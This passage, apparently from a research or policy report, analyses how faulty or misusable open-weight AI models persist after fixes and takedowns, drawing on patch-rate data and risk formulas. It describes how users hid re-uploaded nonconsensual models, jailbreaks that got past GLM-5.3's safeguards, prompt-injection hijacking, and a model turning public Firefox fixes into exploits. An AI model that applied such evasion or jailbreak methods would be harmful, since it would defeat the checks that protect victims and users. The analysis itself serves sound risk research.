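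An exposed machine also lets people misuse a model without having their own copy. A spammer can send requests to a stranger's computer and leave the stranger to pay for the electricity. The owner would presumably want to fix the open setting, which would shut the spammer out, but someone has to contact the owner first. SentinelLABS found that 32% of the exposed machines were hosted by the largest cloud companies, which can disable a customer's machine. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where often nobody can do so. It could not classify 16 to 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

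The scan doesn't measure the persistent share, meaning the fraction of copies that nobody ever updates or retires. The 13% figure describes machines that stayed reachable, but their owners may have replaced the models every month. A machine that appeared only once may have gone behind a firewall and still be running the same old model. Home internet addresses also tend to change, so the scan may have counted one machine as several short-lived ones.

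There are a few hints that old models pile up. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year. Machines on home and telecom networks held more models than others but were less often running one when scanned. This would fit with people adding new models without deleting old ones. But SentinelLABS did not track when each model was replaced, and its ranking by family would look the same if every owner had replaced an older Llama with a newer one.

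The sample is also unusual because it leaves out machines behind a firewall, probably most of them, and anyone using a program other than Ollama. People who accidentally open their computer to the internet may also be worse than average at installing updates. A better study would record the exact version of each model on a broad sample of machines, then check them again after the developer had published a fix. Researchers who did similar work on old software and devices often found long delays in installing fixes.

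### Taking down Stable Diffusion

Takedowns also show how persistent copies are. Campaigners objected to the images people made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to the data Runway had trained it on. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) summarises the case, but was written by people campaigning for the model's removal. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford and the non-profit Thorn reported that people were using freely available image generators to create child sexual abuse material. Some had fine-tuned models on real abuse images to depict particular victims. That December, Stanford researchers found hundreds of abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and many other generators.

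Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub that specialises in image generators, were asked for the article why they still hosted the model. At the end of August 2024 it disappeared from Hugging Face, where people had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the previous month. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred questions to Runway, which didn't reply. Civitai kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would act only on evidence of misuse.

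People had little trouble finding other copies. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads, and two re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth. The weights were two years old, but they counted as new because their pages were new. Together, the two re-uploads had 3.5% of downloads, more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which came first.

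The takedown may still have reduced use somewhat. *SD v1.5*, the Hugging Face page of a group that maintains one of the mirrors, at one point showed 3.77 million downloads for that mirror, and Hugging Face later showed 2.36 million. If these are monthly figures, as is usual on the site, the mirror eventually had less than 40% of the original page's downloads. But other mirrors accounted for some of the difference, and many users were probably moving to newer generators anyway. Automated programs that kept requesting the old address would also no longer have been counted.

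The clearest effect was on default use, because links to Runway's page in software and tutorials stopped working. In the forum post *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327, who wanted to fine-tune the model, mistook the error for a licence problem and asked for access. Someone replied with the address of a mirror. The broken link is a small obstacle for a person willing to ask, but it might stop someone who is only mildly curious, or a program that nobody maintains.

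The takedown also ended what control Runway had left. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, from another mirror, carries a notice that its uploader is not affiliated with Runway. The company could no longer use the page where most users got the model to warn them about a fault. A developer withdrawing a faulty model might do better to keep the page and replace the files with a warning.

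Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said this was to protect against child abuse, since an open model trained on both sexual images and pictures of children could combine them. Some users objected.

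Stable Diffusion versions 2 and 2.1 later disappeared from Hugging Face as well. On the site's forum, one user complained of losing the model mid-project, and another posted a short program for saving four of the remaining mirrors, about 101 GB in all. Copies at large companies also outlasted the originals. *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* remained in Microsoft's model catalogue, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* offered a version converted for Apple computers. The uploader of another copy on Hugging Face asks people for contact details before they download it, and so could at least write to them if a fault were found.

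This takedown mainly inconvenienced people who couldn't run the model themselves. In a forum thread called *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, users who missed the model's style asked for an online version, and a volunteer built one, but it was too slow to be useful without a graphics processor. It's hard to see any gain in safety, because Stability AI had filtered version 2's training data, while mirrors of version 1.5, whose data nobody had filtered, were still easy to get.

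### Re-uploads of WizardLM-2 and Civitai's banned models

Even deleting a model within hours may not stop copies from spreading. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Microsoft requires an internal safety board to approve every model before release, according to a news report that Slashdot reproduced. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and soon re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

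Inference hosts had also been quick to offer the model. OctoAI had just launched WizardLM-2 for its customers when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI then ran the kind of test Microsoft had missed and published the results as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Another host, Novita AI, kept offering the model, as its *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b* page shows. The withdrawal therefore did little to limit access, but it told people that Microsoft hadn't finished testing the model, and at least one deployer acted on that. There may have been little harm to prevent, since Microsoft had skipped a procedure rather than found a particular danger. But a more dangerous model could have spread just as far in the same few hours.

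The models that Civitai banned in May 2025 were more clearly harmful. They were small add-ons that made an image generator depict a particular real person, usually a female celebrity, and people used them to create sexual images without that person's consent. Civitai banned them under pressure from payment companies, and University of Zurich researchers found that it deleted at least 50,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes what happened next.

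Civitai had given uploaders a short warning, and users were already organising on the chat service Discord to save the models. They wrote a program that moved files to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the models names such as "Test model" there, so that nobody could tell from the page what a file did or find it by searching for a celebrity's name. A separate website served as the index, where anyone who entered a model's old name, address or hash got sample images and a link to the new copy. 404 Media used this website and the Zurich researchers' list to find more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

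On these figures, the copies 404 Media found amount to roughly a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The rest may still exist, because 404 Media counted copies on only one hub and nobody knows how many are on private disks. But the models are harder to find now, since Civitai's visitors can no longer browse to them and have to know about a website that Civitai doesn't link to. The index also relies on the files keeping their original hashes, and Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find them, at least until somebody altered the files slightly.

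Making access harder can reduce harm considerably here, even if it stops only casual users, because the harm falls roughly in line with the number of people making such images. That isn't true of help with building a weapon, where a single determined user may be enough to cause the harm.

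## How long unpatched software and devices stay in use and under attack

There seems to be no study of how quickly people replace a faulty AI model after its developer publishes a corrected one. Security companies have measured how quickly people patch ordinary software for years, and they tend to find that many users install a fix within weeks, others take months, and some never install it. Software makers can deliver fixes in ways that developers of open-weight models can't, so these figures are probably closer to a best case for models than to a forecast.

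### How quickly organisations install fixes

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have already used. Organisations have more reason to fix these than almost any others. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) tracks how long they stayed open at more than 10,000 organisations between late 2021 and late 2025. Qualys sells software that scans companies' machines for flaws. The study covers about a billion cases, each consisting of one flaw on one machine, and includes those still unfixed. An average repair time leaves out unfixed cases, which makes a backlog look smaller than it is.

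| Time since CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 days | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Each year in the table ends in October. The catalogue was new in 2022, so that column is the least typical.

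Repairs slow sharply over time. In the 2025 data, 452 million cases were open when CISA listed the flaw, and organisations closed 59% of them within 28 days. Between six months and a year after listing, they closed only about 6% of the remaining cases every 28 days. At the first month's pace, a few thousand cases would have been open after a year, but 47 million were. Estimates of the risk over a model's whole life should therefore not assume that the early pace continues.

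Organisations did worse in 2025 than in 2024, although the median time from detection to repair, among cases that were eventually closed, was nine days in both years. The number of cases grew by 78%, and Abbasi (2026) points out in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that organisations fell behind even though they closed more cases than ever before. Qualys, which sells automated repair, concludes that companies need to automate their repairs, but the curve is useful whether or not one accepts that advice.

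Some repairs also take far longer than average. Qualys examined 52 well-known flaws, and for one in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, the median repair took 530 days. Quick patching would not always have helped, because attackers had used 26 of the 52 flaws before anyone disclosed them publicly.

Across all software, the share of flaws that persist is probably higher than 9%, because the data come mostly from companies that pay for a scanner and have a fair idea of what they own. Home users and small firms are mostly left out. Qualys also had less time to observe flaws that CISA listed late in the year, which can make the end of the curve look slightly better than it was. The figures are also less precise than they look. For 2025, the main part of the Qualys report has 11.9% of cases open after 90 days, while the appendix has 20.6% after 91 days. Qualys says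 the two parts cover slightly different months, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecom company's yearly report on data breaches, contains the same curve from the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue flaws on their systems, down from 38% the year before. This figure, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, sounds much worse than the curve partly because it treats a flaw as fixed only if the organisation patched every affected machine. A company that patched 999 of 1,000 laptops would fall into the partly fixed group, which made up 58% of the total. The strict count is still reasonable, since an attacker may need only the remaining laptop.

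CISA's own 2026 review is a little more encouraging. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure now patch catalogue flaws faster than in earlier years, though they still miss CISA's deadlines. This is consistent with the Qualys data, in which the average repair time fell from 32 days to 24 for cases that were eventually closed.

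Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, used 30 months of data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to track how many systems remained vulnerable to flaws in the catalogue. For most flaws, the number fell slowly and fairly steadily, then levelled out. Kopriva attributed the sharp drops to owners retiring old systems. For example, the number of mail servers with a 2021 flaw in Microsoft Exchange dropped in late April and early May 2023, just after Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2013. Shodan can detect only 200 to 250 of the catalogue's flaws, and it relies on what systems reveal about themselves, so it may count a patched system as vulnerable. Still, the timing suggests that replacing old systems can remove more faulty copies than repairing them does, which is one argument for rules that force old products out of use.

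### Why owners leave some copies unpatched

Some systems have nobody looking after them. Qualys mentions forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that staff installed without telling the IT department. Responsibility can also be unclear inside a single program. Developers build software from components that other people publish, and those contain further components, so a team may depend on a faulty one it never chose. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) analyses downloads from Maven Central, a large public library of Java components. It describes teams that copy old settings from one project to the next because nobody is responsible for revisiting them.

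Other owners know about the fix but worry that it might break something. For example, operators of large data-processing systems often keep an old version of snappy, a compression component, because a new one might slow their systems down. Sonatype found that 99.58% of snappy downloads were of a version with a known flaw.

Updating can also take a lot of work. A component called commons-lang got an incompatible successor more than a decade ago, and programs written for the old series need extensive changes to use the new one. When a flaw in the old series was fixed in July 2025, the fix came out only in the new series. In the months that followed, people downloaded the vulnerable version more than 155 million times, 99.88% of all downloads of the component.

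Sonatype estimates that only about 0.5% of Java components have no fix at all, while some 95% of the vulnerable components people downloaded already had a safer version. Old hardware lacks fixes much more often, because manufacturers stop writing them for products they no longer support.

Sometimes it makes sense to leave a flaw unpatched for a while. In June 2026, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. An organisation may also use a compensating control, a protection around a component it can't fix, such as cutting an old machine off from the internet. So attackers can't always exploit a case that is still open in the Qualys data.

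### How old the flaws are that attackers use

Publicly known flaws have identifiers that include a year, such as CVE-2018-10561. This makes old flaws easy to count, though the counts are harder to interpret.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, counted 241 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue in 2025. Of these, 94 (39%) had identifiers from 2024 or earlier, and the oldest dated from 2007. Many of the 94 may not have been very old, since a flaw numbered in December 2024 and listed in January 2025 would be among them. The count is also based on when CISA listed each flaw, and attackers may have been using it for years by then. CISA still adds much older flaws. ComplianceHub (2026) noted that two of the six added on 26 August 2026 dated from 2015.

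GreyNoise's *Mass Internet Exploitation Report* (2025) is based on attacks recorded by thousands of decoys imitating real devices, which the company runs in 75 countries. Of the flaws that attackers tried to use in 2024, 40% dated from 2020 or earlier and roughly 10% from 2016 or earlier. Just over 13% were from 2024.

These were attempts on decoys, so they don't show that anyone broke into a real system. Trying an old attack takes an automated program little effort, so it may keep trying long after most of the vulnerable machines have gone. The 40% counts each flaw once, however many attacks it attracted, and includes only flaws for which GreyNoise has written a detection rule. The company also moved to a new network of decoys in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable.

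Verizon found that 991 of the 1,526 flaws in CISA's catalogue in February 2026 had seen some attack activity in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of those 991 were attacked almost constantly, on 96% of days on average, and 80% of this group had identifiers from before 2024. But the constantly attacked flaws may be hardly any older than the catalogue as a whole. According to Cisco Talos's figures, CISA added 427 flaws in 2024 and 2025 together, so no more than about 30% of the catalogue can have identifiers from those two years.

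How recently attackers have used a flaw seems to predict the danger better than the flaw's age does. Verizon used six years of data on about 1,000 flaws to estimate the chance that attackers would use a flaw again within 30 days. That chance roughly halves once the flaw has gone unused for a month, halves again by three months, and again by about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that attackers have never used. An unpatched copy can therefore become somewhat safer as attackers lose interest. Verizon attributes the decline to the effort of maintaining many attacks at once, which it warns AI tools could reduce.

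Criminals also look for old flaws. IT Brew's *Old vulnerabilities continue to be a blind spot for organizations* reports a study by the security company TrendAI, in which 70% of the attack programs people requested between January 2023 and January 2026 were for flaws at least two years old. The study counted requests, not attacks. Price may explain much of the demand. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told Cybersecurity Dive that older attack programs cost less on criminal markets, that old flaws are well documented, and that defenders often don't watch for them.

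### WannaCry and the emergency fix for old Windows

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a program that breaks into Windows computers through a flaw in file sharing. Microsoft released a fix for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May, a worm called WannaCry began copying itself from machine to machine. It used EternalBlue to break in, then encrypted people's files and demanded payment. Owners had had 59 days to install the fix, but WannaCry is usually estimated to have infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

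Microsoft had stopped general support for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, so most owners of those systems, who had no special support contract, could not get the March fix. Within about a day of the outbreak, Microsoft released fixes for all three to everyone.

Most WannaCry victims, however, were running a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. The security company Kaspersky reported that about 98% of the infected machines it saw ran Windows 7, for which the fix had been available since March. XP machines often crashed before the worm could spread from them. In England, the worm disrupted about a third of National Health Service (NHS) trusts. Britain's National Audit Office reported that most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7 without the patch, although the health service's IT body had told trusts in March and April to install it.

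The outbreak slowed after a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the worm checked before it ran. Once the address existed, most copies stopped spreading, but registering it did not fix the vulnerable machines. On 27 June, attackers used EternalBlue again in another destructive worm, NotPetya.

### Four years of Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. A flaw in it called Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to record a particular piece of text. Log4j's maintainers published a fix within days, but many other programs contained Log4j. Paganini (2021), in *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns*, reports that Google found 35,863 packages on Maven Central, 8% of the total, using vulnerable versions. The maintainers of those packages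 had to update them, and then the people who used the packages had to update too. When a base model has a fault, the makers and users of models fine-tuned from it face a similar sequence of updates.

The share of Log4j downloads that were still vulnerable halved in about a year, then took up to three more years to halve again. It was nearly half in early 2022, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, and one in four a year after the disclosure, according to Cloud Wars. Sonatype found it was still about 13% in 2025, or some 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Among the ten countries with the most software developers, the 2025 share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India.

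Download counts don't reliably show how much software is in use, just as they don't for models, but the one measurement of running software points to a similar level. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites data from the company Contrast Security, which found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications in late 2024.

As with the Verizon figures, the problem looks worse when counted by organisation. Cloud Wars reports that when a quarter of downloads were vulnerable, the security company Tenable considered 72% of organisations still susceptible. A large organisation may run hundreds of Java programs, and leaving one unpatched is enough to make it susceptible.

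Old software versions can also have flaws that nobody knew about when support ended. An AI system recently found one in Apache Struts, a set of tools for building websites. Hackread's *Patch Now* reports that people downloaded vulnerable versions more than 387,000 times in one week, and that 98% of Struts downloads were of unsupported versions.

### Old routers and cameras in botnets

The most widely attacked flaw in GreyNoise's 2024 data was CVE-2018-10561, which lets a stranger get past the login on a type of home fibre router. Attempts to exploit it came from 96,042 internet addresses, compared with 41,522 for a 2014 flaw in Realtek software for routers, 40,597 for a 2016 flaw in Netgear routers and 17,496 for a flaw in MVPower's security-camera recorders. Attackers mostly want such devices for botnets, networks of hijacked machines they use to overwhelm websites, mine cryptocurrency or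 hide where their attacks come from.

GreyNoise labels the attack on the fibre routers a worm, so many of the 96,042 addresses probably belonged to infected routers scanning for others to infect. The total is not a count of infected routers, though, since one router may appear under several addresses.

Many of these devices will never get a fix. GreyNoise criticises the manufacturer D-Link for refusing to patch products past their end of support, even when tens of thousands of them are still reachable from the internet. It advises owners to turn off remote management, isolate the devices from the rest of their network and consider buying from another company. Few households are likely to do any of this. A hijacked router usually keeps working, so the owner may notice nothing, and most of the harm falls on whoever the botnet attacks.

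In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a botnet of hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had used the botnet to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer supported. With a court's permission, the FBI had sent commands to the routers that deleted the malicious software and cut them off from the botnet. The fix was temporary, since restarting a router undid the FBI's protective changes and left it open to infection again.

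### Which findings apply to AI models

Fixes for defects in models will probably be adopted much as software patches are, because the same causes apply. Nobody will be keeping track of some copies, and some owners will be afraid of breaking a working system. Like a company whose programs depend on the old commons-lang, a company with a heavily fine-tuned model would have to redo earlier work to move to a corrected version. An emergency fix could help even for a model that its developer has abandoned, as Microsoft's fix for Windows XP did, if holders hear about it and install it.

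The percentages are a much less reliable guide to open-weight models. The 9% in the Qualys data comes from companies that had scanners to identify faulty machines, and it concerns flaws that a government agency had publicly told everyone to fix. Few holders of open-weight models have comparable help, so more of them may keep a defective version. But people also seem to switch to newer models faster than companies replace mail servers, and the Exchange case suggests that replacement can take many defective copies out of use. It is hard to say which effect is larger without repeated checks on the same machines.

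The figures on attacks apply only to defects that an attacker can exploit. Log4Shell is a good comparison for a model that reads incoming email and can operate other software, because in both cases a stranger may be able to cause harm by sending the right text. Verizon's finding that attackers lose interest in old flaws might also hold for such a model. But a model that gives wrong medical advice causes harm without an attacker, for as long as patients or doctors rely on it.

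The comparison with unpatched software mostly fails for misuse capabilities. The people behind WannaCry, the Log4Shell attacks and the router botnets all needed other people's unpatched machines, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can use a private copy. In the software data, the owners who keep running old versions are largely busy, cautious or unaware, and reminders or automatic updates might reach some of them, whereas a malicious holder of model weights keeps the old version on purpose.

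Waiting for old models to be retired doesn't solve this problem either. A company gives up an old mail server because running it without support has become a burden. Someone misusing a model may move to a more capable one, but has reason to keep the old copy if the new one refuses their requests. The authorities also couldn't clean up a private copy the way the FBI cleaned up the routers, which it could reach only because they were connected to the internet.

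The software evidence does apply when people misuse a model that someone else is running, as on the exposed Ollama machines that SentinelLABS found. Their owners are in much the same position as owners of hijacked routers. The machines still work and much of the harm falls on strangers, so many owners will probably be slow to act.

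## Estimating the risk over a model's whole life

A downloaded copy's capabilities stay the same, but its danger also depends on the tools people attach to it, the price of computing power, the security of the software attackers might use it against, and the other models available at the time. To estimate the risk over a model's whole life, a developer therefore has to guess how these factors will change.

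### What makes an old model more dangerous

An old model can do more when people give it better information. CyberGym tests models on tasks based on flaws in real software, with several levels that give the model different amounts of information about each flaw. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article about a recent Chinese model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time at the level with the least information and 17.12% at the level with the most, with the same software around it each time.

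Attackers can get some of this information from the people who repair software. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a fix some time before users receive it, and anyone who reads the code can try to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this delay. They gave GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It succeeded against all six, for about $1,000 in computing costs each. A user only had to open the model's web page for it to read a file from their computer and send it to the attacker.

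GLM-5.3's weights didn't change during those six weeks, but each new batch of published fixes gave the model new material for attacks. Fixes published in 2030 may do the same, if the model can still analyze the software then. The attacks were somewhat more expensive than they sound, since the researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including the test environment. They spent about as much on Google Chrome without producing a working attack.

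Holders can also train an old model further. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking achieved little in 2025, but anyone with the weights can try again whenever a new method or dataset comes out. Anyone who succeeds can share the result. Tse and colleagues note that someone who has removed a model's safeguards can pass the altered version on to many users.

Running a model also gets cheaper, though probably more slowly than the best-known figures suggest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, which found that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score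 for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The decline in the cost of a given score slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one maths test and 3.23-fold on another.

Epoch AI's figures follow the cheapest model that reaches the score at any given time, which is often a new one. Someone who keeps running the same old model saves money only through cheaper chips and more efficient software for running it. Roodman and Bye describe the overall fall as six times faster than the fall in the price of computing, so applying the 13-fold yearly saving to an old model would greatly overstate how quickly it becomes affordable. The larger effect of falling costs is that new, smaller models can soon do what only a large one could before. According to Epoch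 AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models of any kind by a year or less.

Researchers and attackers keep finding new ways to make models misbehave. In a hijacking attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it will follow them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, and none succeeded. That's reassuring for a deployer now, but a copy that resists every attack known in 2026 may be defenceless against one invented in 2028.

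Mcmurchie (2026) expects the same of safeguards against misuse, and predicts in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that today's best models will be trivial to jailbreak by 2035. This should worry a company that lets the public use an old model and relies on its built-in refusals. It matters less to a malicious person with a private copy of open weights, who can often remove the refusals on the first day.

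### What makes it less dangerous

A newer model can make an older one almost irrelevant. On one level of CyberGym, noze reports success rates of 23.5% for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, all run with the same supporting software. An attacker who can download GLM-5.1 has little use for GLM-4.7.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the falling price of running leading models at any given level of performance also makes the threat from open models smaller than it appears. This is plausible for ordinary users. If a hosted model is better and cheap, many will stop running an old download, and its defects will no longer affect them. But malicious users may care more about having a model with no safeguards and no host watching them, and may pay extra for it.

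Defenders can also repair the software an old model might attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders used this head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A flaw remains on each machine until the owner installs a fix, but after that no model can exploit it there. For example, GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

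People also stop using old models, which ends the harm from a defect but leaves a misuse capability for the owner to return to.

### Counting copies with a defect

The harm from a defect depends partly on how many faulty copies people are still running. A simple estimate divides them into copies that owners replace or retire at a steady rate and copies that they never replace. If the developer publishes a corrected version at time zero, the number of faulty copies still in use *t* years later is:

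N(t) = N₀[(1 − p)e^(−kt) + p]

N₀ is the number of faulty copies at the start, p is the persistent share, and k is the rate at which the other copies go out of use. The half-life, the time it takes for half of those other copies to go out of use, may be easier to think about than k. It equals ln 2 ÷ k, or about 0.69 ÷ k.

Someone who runs a faulty copy for ten years has ten times as long to come to harm as someone who runs it for one. To allow for this, the formula below adds up the copies in use over a period of T years. The result is in copy-years, where one copy-year means one faulty copy in use for one year:

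total copy-years = N₀[(1 − p)(1 − e^(−kT))/k + pT]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 100,000 faulty copies, a half-life of one year and a persistent share of 10%. The 90,000 replaceable copies drop to 45,000 after one year, 22,500 after two and fewer than 100 after ten, which adds up to about 130,000 copy-years over the decade. The 10,000 persistent copies, which nobody ever updates, add another 100,000. They therefore contribute more than two-fifths of the total of about 230,000 copy-years, and they make up most of the faulty copies in use from a little over three years after the correction.

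The table shows the ten-year total for other values, still starting from 100,000 copies.

| Half-life of the replaceable copies | Persistent share 1% | Persistent share 10% | Persistent share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 81,000 | 165,000 | 258,000 |
| 1 year | 153,000 | 230,000 | 315,000 |
| 2 years | 287,000 | 352,000 | 424,000 |

If hardly any copies are persistent, getting people to update faster helps a lot. With a persistent share of 1%, cutting the half-life from one year to six months nearly halves the total. With a share of 20%, the same change reduces the total by less than a fifth. Extending the period to 20 years raises the total in the original example from 230,000 to 330,000 copy-years, and persistent copies account for nearly all of the increase.

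Nobody has measured p or k for an AI model. The 10% in the example is close to the 9% of cases still open after a year in the Qualys data on ordinary software. But organisations were still slowly closing those cases, so it may be too pessimistic to assume that the last tenth of copies would remain forever. If those copies had a half-life of five years, they would contribute about 54,000 copy-years over the ten years instead of 100,000.

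The formula may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that nobody starts using the faulty version after the correction comes out. People kept downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from mirrors after the original page had gone, and some software fetches old models automatically. Owners of derivatives will probably also be slower to switch than people who run the original. Giving each group its own N₀, p and k and adding the results would be more accurate.

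### From copies to harm

To get from copies to harm, one also needs the number of successful attacks per copy each year, a(t), and the average harm from each attack, h(t). The expected harm over T years is:

H = ∫₀ᵀ N(t) · a(t) · h(t) dt

This means multiplying the three quantities at each moment and adding up the results. If, to use invented numbers again, attackers succeed against one in every 1,000 copies a year and each successful attack costs the victim $10,000, the 230,000 copy-years in the example lead to about 230 successful attacks and $2.3 million in losses.

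The result depends heavily on how the attack rate changes, which can matter more than anything in the table above. If the rate starts at one in 1,000 and halves every year, there will be about 80 attacks over the ten years, and fewer than a fifth will hit the persistent copies. If it doubles every two years instead, there will be about 1,150, with nearly four-fifths hitting the persistent copies. A developer facing a falling attack rate gets most of the benefit from quick updates in the first year or two, but reaching the last few owners becomes more important if the rate is rising.

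It's hard to say which is more likely. Verizon's finding that attackers lose interest in old software flaws suggests a falling rate, but AI tools like the one Ament and colleagues tested may make it easier to keep old attacks going.

The average harm per attack can hide large differences between copies. Hijacking a model that can read a company's email and make payments does far more damage than hijacking one that only answers questions. The estimate will be too high if the persistent copies are mostly forgotten experiments, but it could be much too low if many are inside products that people rely on every day. For a defect that causes harm without an attacker, such as wrong medical advice, a(t) would be the rate of harmful mistakes. Counting answers would then make more sense than counting copies, since an inference host can serve many people from one copy.

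### Why this doesn't work for misuse capabilities

Copy-years are a poor guide to the risk from a misuse capability, because one retained copy can be enough for an attack. Even if an effort got most malicious holders to give up their copies, it could easily fail to prevent one. Suppose 20 holders want to use a model for a serious attack, and each has a 90% chance of giving up or losing their copy. The chance that at least one still has it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real figure would probably be higher, since these holders have the most reason to keep a copy and could get another from someone else.

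For this kind of harm, it's more useful to ask how many people want to cause it and could do so only with the model's help. Some would fail even with help because they lack money, equipment or laboratory skills, while a government weapons programme may not need the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing possible attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can keep going. Developers would state these assumptions before testing a model, so others could see which attackers the result applies to.

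The number of copies held by malicious users still matters for harms that grow with the number of people misusing a model, such as sexual images or scams.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate should focus on marginal risk, because some attackers could succeed without a given model. They define an open model's marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus may add little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

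Their method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then assesses the existing risk without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out at least part of it. They stress that those six studies are insufficient by themselves to show that open models add risk, but that this doesn't make them wrong.

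They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Older image-editing tools could produce such images, but a fine-tuned open model made them much easier for people with no expertise to create, and the model could run on a laptop or phone. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

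Kapoor and colleagues made that second judgement in February 2024, on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly change the balance between the two. These assumptions look much less safe now. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious users can do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in saying this. But Ament and colleagues, who don't work for either company, met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

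If a release is judged by its marginal risk, it matters only until an equal model or an adequate defence exists, even though its weights may be around for decades. Suppose a release leads to 12 extra attacks a year, and six months later another developer publishes a model that is just as useful to attackers. The first release is responsible for about six extra attacks, because after those six months the attackers would have had the capability anyway.

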